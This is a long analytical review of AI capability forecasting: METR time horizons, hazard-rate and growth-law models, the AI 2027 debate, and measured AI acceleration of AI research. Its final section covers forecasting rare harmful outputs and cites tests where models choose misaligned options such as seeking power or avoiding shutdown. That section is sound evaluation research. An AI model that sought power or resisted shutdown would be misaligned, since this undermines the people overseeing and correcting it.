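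Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had to choose between those trends when she predicted, on 14 January 2026, what the longest horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her January forecast much too low. Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours was only half her median for the end of the year, but ten months remained. She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. With a month left, the reported figure is at the 80th percentile of her January forecast and less than half her March guess. She relied too heavily on the long-run trend in January and may have overreacted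 to one imprecise measurement in March.

### Do AIs fail at a steady rate?

None of these curves explains why AIs fail more often on longer tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple mechanism in 2025: an AI has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, counted in human time. Its chance of success then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

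p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If an AI's failure rate is constant throughout a task, a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, h, has a 25% chance of success, and one three times as long has 12.5%. The 80% horizon is then h · log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 times the 50% horizon, for every AI. METR's logistic has a second parameter, β, that lets this ratio vary, so anyone can compare the prediction with METR's estimates.

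| AI | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | h | 0.32h | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (first estimate) | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |

METR's page confirms the 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The table's figures for Opus 4.6 are from February 2026. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values. That correction probably explains why Cotra gave about 12 hours two days later. With that figure and the same 80% horizon, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would be 0.09, compared with about 0.2 in Kwa and colleagues' original paper. A forecaster who assumed a constant hazard rate when calculating Opus 4.6's 80% horizon from its first 50% estimate would get 4 hours 40 minutes, more than four times too long.

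The mechanism might still be right for each task. Suppose an AI fails at a constant rate within each task, but half the tasks are easy for it, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Its average success rate falls to 80% at 44 minutes, because it already fails many of the hard tasks, but doesn't reach 50% until 4 hours 54 minutes, because it still completes nearly all the easy ones. The ratio of the two times is 0.15, although either kind of task alone would give 0.32.

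Repeated attempts show that tasks of similar length do differ this much. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If its chance of success depended only on length, six attempts would all end the same way on about 3% to 7% of such tasks. Across all the AIs and tasks in their data, Nguyen and Fithian found that every attempt had the same result in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect from independent attempts under a model based on length alone.

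With a suitable mix of difficulties, Ord's mechanism even produces METR's curve. If failure rates vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution with average λ, the average success rate is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + λt)

The log-odds are then −ln(λt), which is METR's logistic with β equal to 0.69 and a ratio of 0.25. GPT-5's lower ratio would require failure rates to vary more widely than this model assumes. But a hazard rate that falls during each task could also lower the ratio. The rate might fall because an AI that gets through the first hour has usually found a sound approach. Averages over many tasks can't distinguish the two explanations, but records of when failures occur within a task could help.

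The choice of equation matters much more when the work must be highly reliable. Based on the first estimates for Opus 4.6, a constant hazard rate implies a 99% horizon of about 13 minutes, while METR's fitted logistic implies nine seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

Even the 80% horizon is in dispute. Moss calculated that the most recent model would have an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only five or six minutes on tasks picked at random. The METR author who replied gave METR's own figure as 42 minutes, apparently for Opus 4.5. A statistician who works with METR suggested that Moss had mistaken errors in the recorded human completion times for differences in difficulty. Some of those times are only guesses,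 and where METR had both a guess and a measurement, perhaps 60% of the guesses were within a factor of three. Moss's correction lowers the 80% trend, so an AI reaches any given horizon later, but it barely changes how fast the horizon grows.

### Is every tenfold increase equally hard?

METR and Moss both assume that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the data choose the curve:

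ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here f converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for an AI. It is a flexible curve that never falls, and all 26 AIs share it. The fitted curve is close to a straight line for most of the 228 tasks but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's plot.

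To test the flexible curve, they held back a fifth of METR's 79 families of related tasks at a time and predicted those results from the rest. They compared it with a version of METR's model in which all AIs share one slope, which does better than METR's headline version on nearly every score. The flexible curve had the better average on all 12 scores, as did a second model that also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

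Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For some of these, the new horizon falls outside METR's 95% range. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than its current level.

Besides horizons, the second model gives each AI an ability score, and the speed of progress measured by these scores is almost unchanged. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the scores and found that they matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore be better measures of general ability at software tasks than of the time those tasks take people. A speed-up in METR's plot across these AIs is also a speed-up in ability on this scale, and the flat stretch can't have caused it.

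Ability on this scale rises in a straight line when METR's horizon rises exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say whether AI ability itself is growing exponentially without a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement. This seems right, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know when an AI will complete a particular kind of task. They need the relation between length and difficulty to hold for tasks beyond those METR has tested, which took people up to about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must. Steady gains in ability would make the horizon shoot upwards if f goes flat again at a few weeks, but would slow its growth if f gets steeper.

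### Measuring the longest tasks

The longest tasks have the most influence on current estimates, and METR knows least about them. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, which left few tasks hard enough to distinguish it from a better model. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

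*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried through the whole calculation the uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

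The doubling time holds up because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Only an error that grows with task length changes the slope. Going from GPT-4's four minutes to a 40-hour week takes about nine doublings, so if METR had overestimated only the longest tasks, by a factor of two, the doubling time would be about 11% too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could cause an error that grows with task length.

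METR warns that its time horizon doesn't mean an AI can do every job of that length. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. The people it times have little background on each task, much like new hires, so an experienced employee might do a "two-hour" task faster. AIs do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects the horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian also cite studies in which the time a task takes people was a poor predictor of AI success on video understanding and on a broad range of workplace tasks.

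At longer horizons, it is also less clear what counts as one task. METR excludes work that people could easily split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task. Cotra points out that a team can usually divide up a month of software work, and can almost always divide up a project that would take one person years. METR may therefore find few suitable tasks of those lengths, and may have none with which to test a 125-year horizon.

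## Do models of what drives AI progress forecast better than the trend?

METR's trend line has only a starting point and a slope, so a forecaster who expects a change in chips, researchers or AI assistants in 2028 has no variable to adjust. Some forecasters therefore derive the curve from computing power, research effort and the help that AI gives to the people building it. Their models can estimate the effect of such a change, but they require numbers that nobody has measured well.

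### An equation for AI that improves AI

In their simplest form, many of these models come down to one growth law:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the AI's ability, k sets the speed, and r controls how the speed of improvement depends on the ability reached so far. Von Foerster's population equation was the same law with r close to 2. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how it follows from assumptions about research:

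1. Progress depends on the amount of research labour, L, and on how far the technology has already come: dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β). The economist Charles Jones proposed this form for technology in general. The exponent λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and β is positive because good ideas get harder to find.
2. If AIs do all the research, the labour is the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency A with which they use it, so L = CA.
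3. Substituting this gives dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β). If C stays constant, this is the growth law with r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if the extra labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The table shows how long A takes to grow by various factors if it starts at a rate that would double it in a year. The last row is explained below.

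| Growth law | Years to 10 times | Years to 1,000 times | Years to a million times | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 4.2 | 21.5 | 107 | Never |
| r = 1 (exponential) | 3.3 | 10.0 | 19.9 | Never |
| r = 1.2 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| A log A | 2.9 | 6.9 | 10.9 | Never |

Ability reaches infinity at a finite date only if r is above 1. The cases would be hard to tell apart from early data, as they are when the same law is used in epidemiology. After ability first doubles, its growth rate has fallen by 13% if r is 0.8 and risen by 15% if r is 1.2.

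Steady exponential growth looks very unlikely in this family of curves, because it requires r to be exactly 1. Economists call this a knife-edge. The family also has no curve that outgrows every exponential without reaching infinity. Ord argues that the choice of a power law does most of the work here. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of their total number, because they learn a little from each other. Then

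dA/dt = kA log A

Growth keeps speeding up but never reaches infinity. The last row of the table starts with 1,000 researchers. Their growth rate has doubled by the time there are a million and tripled by the time there are a billion.

Ord thinks this equation would matter little if research were continuous. But AI improves in steps, because somebody has to design, train and test each new model before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time. Ability can become infinite by a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many steps to happen before then.

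For example, suppose each generation doubles ability, the first takes four months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Ability would become infinite after 40 months. But if no generation can take less than a month, ability grows by a factor of about eight million in those 40 months and then keeps doubling every month. Ord expects a similar pattern, in which growth speeds up while AI shortens the generation time, settles into a faster exponential, and eventually levels off.

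A forecaster who sees monthly growth rise from 10% to 20% and then 30% can't conclude that the curve will become vertical, because growth rates that rise by a constant amount never produce a vertical curve.

### A doubling time that keeps shrinking

The best-known forecast of this kind, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), used a shrinking doubling time. It described month by month how AI might automate its own development in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year, although their median dates were later. One of the supporting forecasts extended the trend in METR's 80% time horizon and gave a 40% to 45% probability to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

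If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes d times as long as the last, n doublings take

4 · (1 + d + d² + … + d^(n−1)) = 4 · (1 − d^n) / (1 − d) months

When d is below 1, d^n shrinks to nothing as n grows, so all the infinitely many doublings fit into 4/(1 − d) months.

| Months to reach | d = 0.9 | d = 0.95 | d = 1 | d = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 doublings | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
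| 10 doublings | 26 | 32 | 40 | 50 |
| 20 doublings | 35 | 51 | 80 | 132 |
| Infinity | 40 | 80 | Never | Never |

The forecast started from a horizon of 15 minutes. Five doublings would raise that to eight hours, at which point the curves are still only a few months apart. Ten doublings would raise it to 256 hours, and twenty to about 130 years of full-time work.

This is the same growth law in different notation, with r = 1 − log₂ d, so d = 0.9 corresponds to r = 1.15 and d = 0.95 to r = 1.07. The supporting forecast also assumed that AI would speed up research and applied that speed-up to every curve, so even the curve it labeled exponential grew faster than exponentially.

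The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a new model, the AI Futures Model, around the end of 2025. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, and d now sets how much effective compute each doubling needs relative to the one before. The team's median for d was 0.92. With the model's default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moves the arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045. With settings chosen to reproduce the AI 2027 story, changing d from 0.85 to 1 moves it from December 2027 to November 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds that d could move the arrival of an automated coder, defined as AI so useful for programming that a company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using it, from 2028 to 2049.

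Moss's reanalysis found that METR's data barely constrain when such a curve would reach infinity, so the forecasters have to choose d mainly by argument.

### Must the time horizon become infinite?

Their main argument is that if AI eventually becomes better than people at every kind of programming, including planning a long project and noticing its own mistakes, it could complete any task that people can, however long it takes them. Its time horizon would then be infinite. If it gets there with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some stage have grown faster than exponentially.

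The forecasters support this with a thought experiment about human programmers who work 100 times faster, and so could make 100 separate attempts in the time allowed for a task. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and they can recognise a success, they have an 87% chance of completing the task. Their 80% horizon would have no limit, provided that the chance per attempt never falls much below 2% on longer tasks.

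The usual objection assumes a constant hazard rate, as Ord proposed for METR's tasks. If an AI makes irreversible mistakes at a constant rate, cutting that rate tenfold makes its time horizon ten times longer but still finite.

The two sides therefore disagree about how the hazard rate behaves over very long tasks. The 80% horizon can be infinite only if the hourly chances of a fatal mistake, added up over an endless project, total less than about 0.22. That is possible if an AI becomes less likely to make a fatal mistake as a project goes on, for instance because it tests its work and fixes the errors it finds. Nobody has data on tasks nearly long enough to check this.

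An infinite horizon might also be less dramatic than it sounds. Ord compares the horizon to an engineer's mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when a machine is 100% reliable. An AI could become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses and still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

Even if the horizon must become infinite, we can't tell from that when growth will start to speed up. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, expects a substantial effect once tasks take people weeks or months, because a four-month project needs much more planning and error-correction than a one-month project, while the difference between a four-hour task and a one-hour task is smaller. He bases this on his own programming experience and doesn't claim much confidence in it.

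### The 2025 critique and the replies

The most detailed attack on the original forecast was *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. Titotal objected more to the grounds for the curve than to the dates. For example, the forecasters had argued that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. That matches a d of 0.9, since each step is about six doublings and 0.9⁶ is 0.53. But titotal doubted that the second step would be easier, because AIs learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

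If companies now release models sooner after training them than they used to, real progress has been slower than release dates suggest, because the older models were finished longer before their release. The forecasters had instead cited the shorter delay as a sign of acceleration, and Lifland agreed to remove that argument. They had also fixed d at exactly 0.9 in every simulation, although it was among the most important numbers in the model.

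The date when the curve reaches infinity also depends only on the first doubling time and d, so an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. The forecasters replied that a weaker AI should start with a longer doubling time, because they assume doubling gets easier as AI becomes more capable. If the first doubling from 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, the forecast's median, an AI at 15 nanoseconds would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This reply answers the objection about the starting value but gives no new reason to believe that d is 0.9.

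To show how little the data narrowed the choice of curve, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's results, both growing faster than an exponential. Both passed close to every point, but the shrinking-doubling curve reached an infinite horizon before 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months in 2030. Another graph showed six curves, each backed by a plausible argument about which data points to trust. Depending on the curve, superhuman coding would arrive anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never.

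Run backwards, the model put AI research in 2022 at about 60% of the speed it would have had without any AI help, which the forecasters traced to a bug. Fixing the bug moved the median date by about nine months, and all the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability for a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The team paid both critics $500. It conceded that its case for the curve had been underdeveloped, but after more thought decided that it should have given faster-than-exponential growth more weight.

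titotal and the forecasters also disagree about what such a model is for. titotal, a physicist, wants a model to have strong theoretical support or a good record on existing data before anyone plans their life around it, and recommends plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters answer that nobody can avoid assuming something about AI progress. Someone deciding whether to start law school, for example, is already assuming something about how soon AI will do legal work, and an explicit model at least opens that assumption to criticism. Other defenders add that a single robust plan may not exist, because the best preparation depends on whether AI arrives in three years or thirty.

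This is a good defence of building models, because nobody could have found the bug if the forecast had been an intuition. It is a weaker defence of any particular date, because readers took the faulty output seriously for two months.

### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original work on time horizons, built a version with eight and left the time horizon out of it altogether. METR published it in February 2026. It works like this:

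- Software efficiency S grows according to Jones's law: dS/dt = R · S^(1−β), where R is the amount of research.
- Research depends on human labour L, computing power C, and the share f of research tasks that AI can do: R = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ.
- The share f follows a logistic curve as the logarithm of effective compute, C · S, increases.

The term L/(1 − f) assumes that people concentrate on whatever AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, people have twice as much time for each remaining task, and if it does 99%, they have 100 times as much. Kwa deliberately made the model cautious. In it, AI never automates everything, the horizon has no effect, and a surplus of one kind of work can't make up for a shortage of another.

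The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. In most simulations, research output grows by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

That date depends surprisingly little on AI speeding up research. Kwa assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. In the middle of his ranges, getting from there to 99% takes a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. He also assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. If both rates continued, AI would reach 99% after 5.7 years, in late 2031. The model's date is a little later because computing power grows more slowly after 2029 and better software gets harder to find, which together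 outweigh the speedup from automation.

The forecast therefore depends mostly on two growth rates and on how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Kwa describes the parameter values as educated guesses. The link between compute and automation is especially uncertain, since raising f from 50% to 73% could take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. He wanted to run a hindcast, but AI automated so little research before 2025 that there is no data to test the main mechanism on.

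### What if computing power grows more slowly?

A causal model is most useful when one of the causes is about to change. Computing power may be the best example, because companies can't increase their spending at the present rate for long. *METR Time Horizons* puts the limit at around 2030, after which further increases on the same scale would cost trillions of dollars.

In Kwa's model, a slowdown in the growth of computing power makes AIs weaker directly and also slows software progress, because researchers have less computing power for experiments. With typical values from his ranges, ζ is about 0.7, so 2.6-fold annual growth in computing power nearly doubles research output each year by itself. At 1.25-fold growth, the lowest rate in the model, computing power adds only about 17% a year. Rosa Del Mar (2026) describes a separate analysis of the same question that used OpenAI as a case study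 and converted the company's past and projected research spending into amounts of computation.

A much simpler model links the time horizon directly to computing power. *METR Time Horizons* cites a finding by Whitfill and others that the horizon and computing power both historically grew three- to fourfold a year. If the horizon increases in proportion to computing power, and growth in computing power slows from 3.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the horizon's doubling time rises from 7 months to over 20. A tenfold increase in the horizon would then take nearly six years instead of two.

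The historical match only weakly supports that link, because computing power and the horizon were both growing exponentially. Cost data could hardly separate Wright's law from Moore's for the same reason. A change of pace in one of them is better evidence. Around 2024 the horizon started growing much faster, although companies were not increasing computing power any faster than before. *METR Time Horizons* attributes this mainly to reinforcement learning, which at first used only a small share of total computing power. That suggests progress depends less on computing power than the simple model assumes, at least while developers keep finding new ways to use it.

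The same post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing power and could no longer expand so quickly. So far, the recent trend has forecast better than this causal argument. METR's November 2026 doubling time was 3.6 months, with no sign of a return to seven months.

### How the forecasts turned out

It is too early to test the dates, but some intermediate predictions can now be checked. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities in their scenario had advanced at about 65% of the pace it described. They later raised the estimate to about 75%, and by August to between 70% and 90%.

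The shrinking-doubling curve did well over its first ten months. Without the extra speed-up from AI research, it gives an 80% horizon of 78 minutes for February 2026, while a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives 70 minutes. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 63 minutes, and its long-run trend would have given about 40. The forecasters did better than the long-run trend because they started from a shorter doubling time, based on recent data. Their assumption that the doubling time shrinks made almost no difference over those ten months.

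The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since then. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of newer METR data, and he cut the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change was a judgement about what the horizon means, and at four months per doubling it alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

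By August the team had come to see the horizon as a poor anchor. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to forecast uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and gave a version with three parameters:

1. Uplift today is 2, so the gain over working without AI is 1.
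2. The gain doubles every five months.
3. An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, or a gain of 19.

By Kokotajlo's numbers, going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Estimates of the present uplift range from 1.04 in a METR study, which METR thinks is too low, to 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. His forecast is an exponential curve fit, though to a quantity closer to the cause the forecasters care about.

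The full model gave similar dates whether the forecasters anchored it to the horizon, to uplift or to AI companies' revenue, which they found encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate models would be, because the anchors only set how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and the rest of the model is shared. The forecasters' own medians still ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, and Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

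### A surprise at Anthropic

In November, outside researchers from METR published an estimate of the feedback that these models describe, after spending eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

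The estimate is uncertain. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and other ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. It also mostly reflects tasks with clear right answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

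The AI Futures Project took the report very seriously. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would give up its human researchers to keep.

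To get new dates, the team used several simple extrapolations alongside the AI Futures Model. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. The team also reran the model and kept only the simulations that matched the present value of 1.7. These gave a median of February 2027, but the team had to discard nearly all the simulations to get it, which makes the model a doubtful guide to the next year. The team couldn't settle on why the model had been wrong.

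This episode is the best evidence so far for causal models, but it also shows a serious failure. A forecaster who extended Anthropic's earlier trend would have expected no acceleration at all. The AI Futures Model included the feedback and correctly predicted the direction of the change, but its estimate of the size was so far off that a decision based on the central forecast would have gone badly wrong. The team estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although measured progress had been behind the scenario. If both figures are right, the model's link between what AI can do and how much it speeds up research needs changing.

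Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the strongest form of the case for a feedback loop. If faster progress produces AI that speeds up progress still more, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period. But the extrapolation relies on one noisy estimate of one company's speed, and the r in the growth law could still be above or below 1.

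Other companies' results were less striking. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and DeepMind credited an unusually good score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. A month later, the lab's head said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, so DeepMind's view may have changed. Even if it hasn't, the two companies could both be right, since one may use AI better than the other or work on problems where AI helps more.

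### Forecasts against work inside the companies

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) makes the best empirical case against both the causal models and the horizon trend. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. He estimated METR-style horizons for the companies' models from their Epoch Capabilities Index scores, then compared these with the length of real task that the models complete 80% of the time.

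| Forecast or estimate | Times OpenAI's internal horizon | Times Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR-style estimate for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |

Naam's METR-style estimate of the length of task the best models could do on 1 September was 26.7 hours. The ratios he gives for that date imply that OpenAI's AI could reliably do tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's about 9 minutes. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier.

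METR had warned that horizons for different kinds of work would differ by orders of magnitude. If the gap stays at a factor of 33, it delays a forecast without changing its shape. That is about five doublings, so at four months each, real work at OpenAI would reach any given horizon 20 months after METR's tasks did. A growing gap would be a bigger problem for the forecast, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied, though four months is a short period for such a noisy quantity. Naam also acknowledges the objections that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some of the tasks staff hand to AI may be impossible.

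OpenAI's figures seem to support the trend more when agents are held to a lower standard of reliability. Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, that improvement equals nearly two doublings of the time horizon in seven months, or one every 3.7 months. This is almost exactly the pace METR measured, although some of the improvement may have come from staff learning which tasks to hand over.

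The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field has hardly any resolved forecasts to learn from, and that nobody independent has validated the field's most influential models. For forecasts a year or so ahead, the recent trend has the better record, because it predicted the November 2026 horizon without any theory. The trend can't predict what happens when spending on chips slows or AI takes over most research. A causal model can at least represent those changes, but the evidence from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI isn't yet consistent enough to set its parameters.

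## Can safety measures be extrapolated in the same way?

Developers also need to forecast how often a model will misbehave once millions of people use it. For rare failures and for repeated attempts, probability theory gives much of the curve's shape, so forecasters mainly have to measure its parameters. No such theory exists for how misbehaviour changes from one generation of models to the next, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 conflict on whether it is rising or falling.

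### The worst prompt in a million

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 prompts, and users then send it a million. The prompt that produces the worst behaviour is probably not among the 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, forecast how bad it will be from how close the test prompts come to causing a failure. Each prompt has some probability p of producing the harmful behaviour, even if p is far too small to show up in a single answer. They convert it into a score that rises with p:

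ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then use extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima:

1. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution.
2. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores follow the type known as the Gumbel distribution. The chance that the maximum is above x is then 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/s)), where μ and s are constants.
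3. For high x, the term e^(−(x−μ)/s) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) almost equals ε when ε is tiny. The chance of exceeding x is therefore about e^(−(x−μ)/s), and its logarithm is a straight line in x.
4. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then a constant plus s · ln n, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the worst score by the same amount.

In terms of probabilities, −ln p falls as a power law in n. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by a quarter, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 10⁻²·⁵, or 0.3%, for the worst in a million. The forecast can therefore reveal a risk even if no failures occurred during the test.

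The theorem allows three types of distribution, so it doesn't determine the curve by itself. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel by an analogy between trying more prompts and training a model for longer, where loss follows a power law. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the line stays straight. If the scores follow a bell curve, their maximum still tends towards a Gumbel distribution, but the line bends slowly as n grows.

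Their simpler baseline, which they call log-normal, makes that assumption. It fits a bell curve to all the scores, whereas their main method fits a line to the ten highest. In the main test, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a particular harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. On average, the line was off by a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude) and the baseline by a factor of about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude). The line's forecast was too low 34% of the time and the baseline's 72%, which matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

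Another test used multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The line's forecasts of the probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no test prompt has made the misaligned option the more likely choice, and in those cases the average errors were 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the baseline.

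These forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the test. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions would take only slightly more extrapolation on their plot. I think this is too optimistic, because going from a thousand prompts to a billion means extending the line twice as far as they tested it.

The line can also fail over a much shorter distance. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, extending the line from 250 prompts to 2,050 gave a forecast 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

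This can happen because the line bends or because the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million is of a dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts from users will contain about 100. If a model's scores on ordinary prompts barely predict its scores on the dangerous kind, no method of extrapolation can help.

### Why repeated attempts give a power law

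An act that a model commits once in 10,000 runs has a 63% chance of happening at least once in 10,000 runs. Forecasting the effect of repeated attempts therefore matters for harm as well as for ability, but mathematics problems are easier to study. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

chance that all k attempts fail = (1 − p)^k

This falls exponentially. But Brown and others found in 2024 that, across a set of problems, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law. When failures are uncommon, that quantity nearly equals the average failure rate.

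Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both can be true. They found that failure fell exponentially on each of 128 mathematics problems. The power law comes from averaging over problems of very different difficulty. A similar mixture of easy and hard tasks turned a constant hazard rate into METR's logistic curve.

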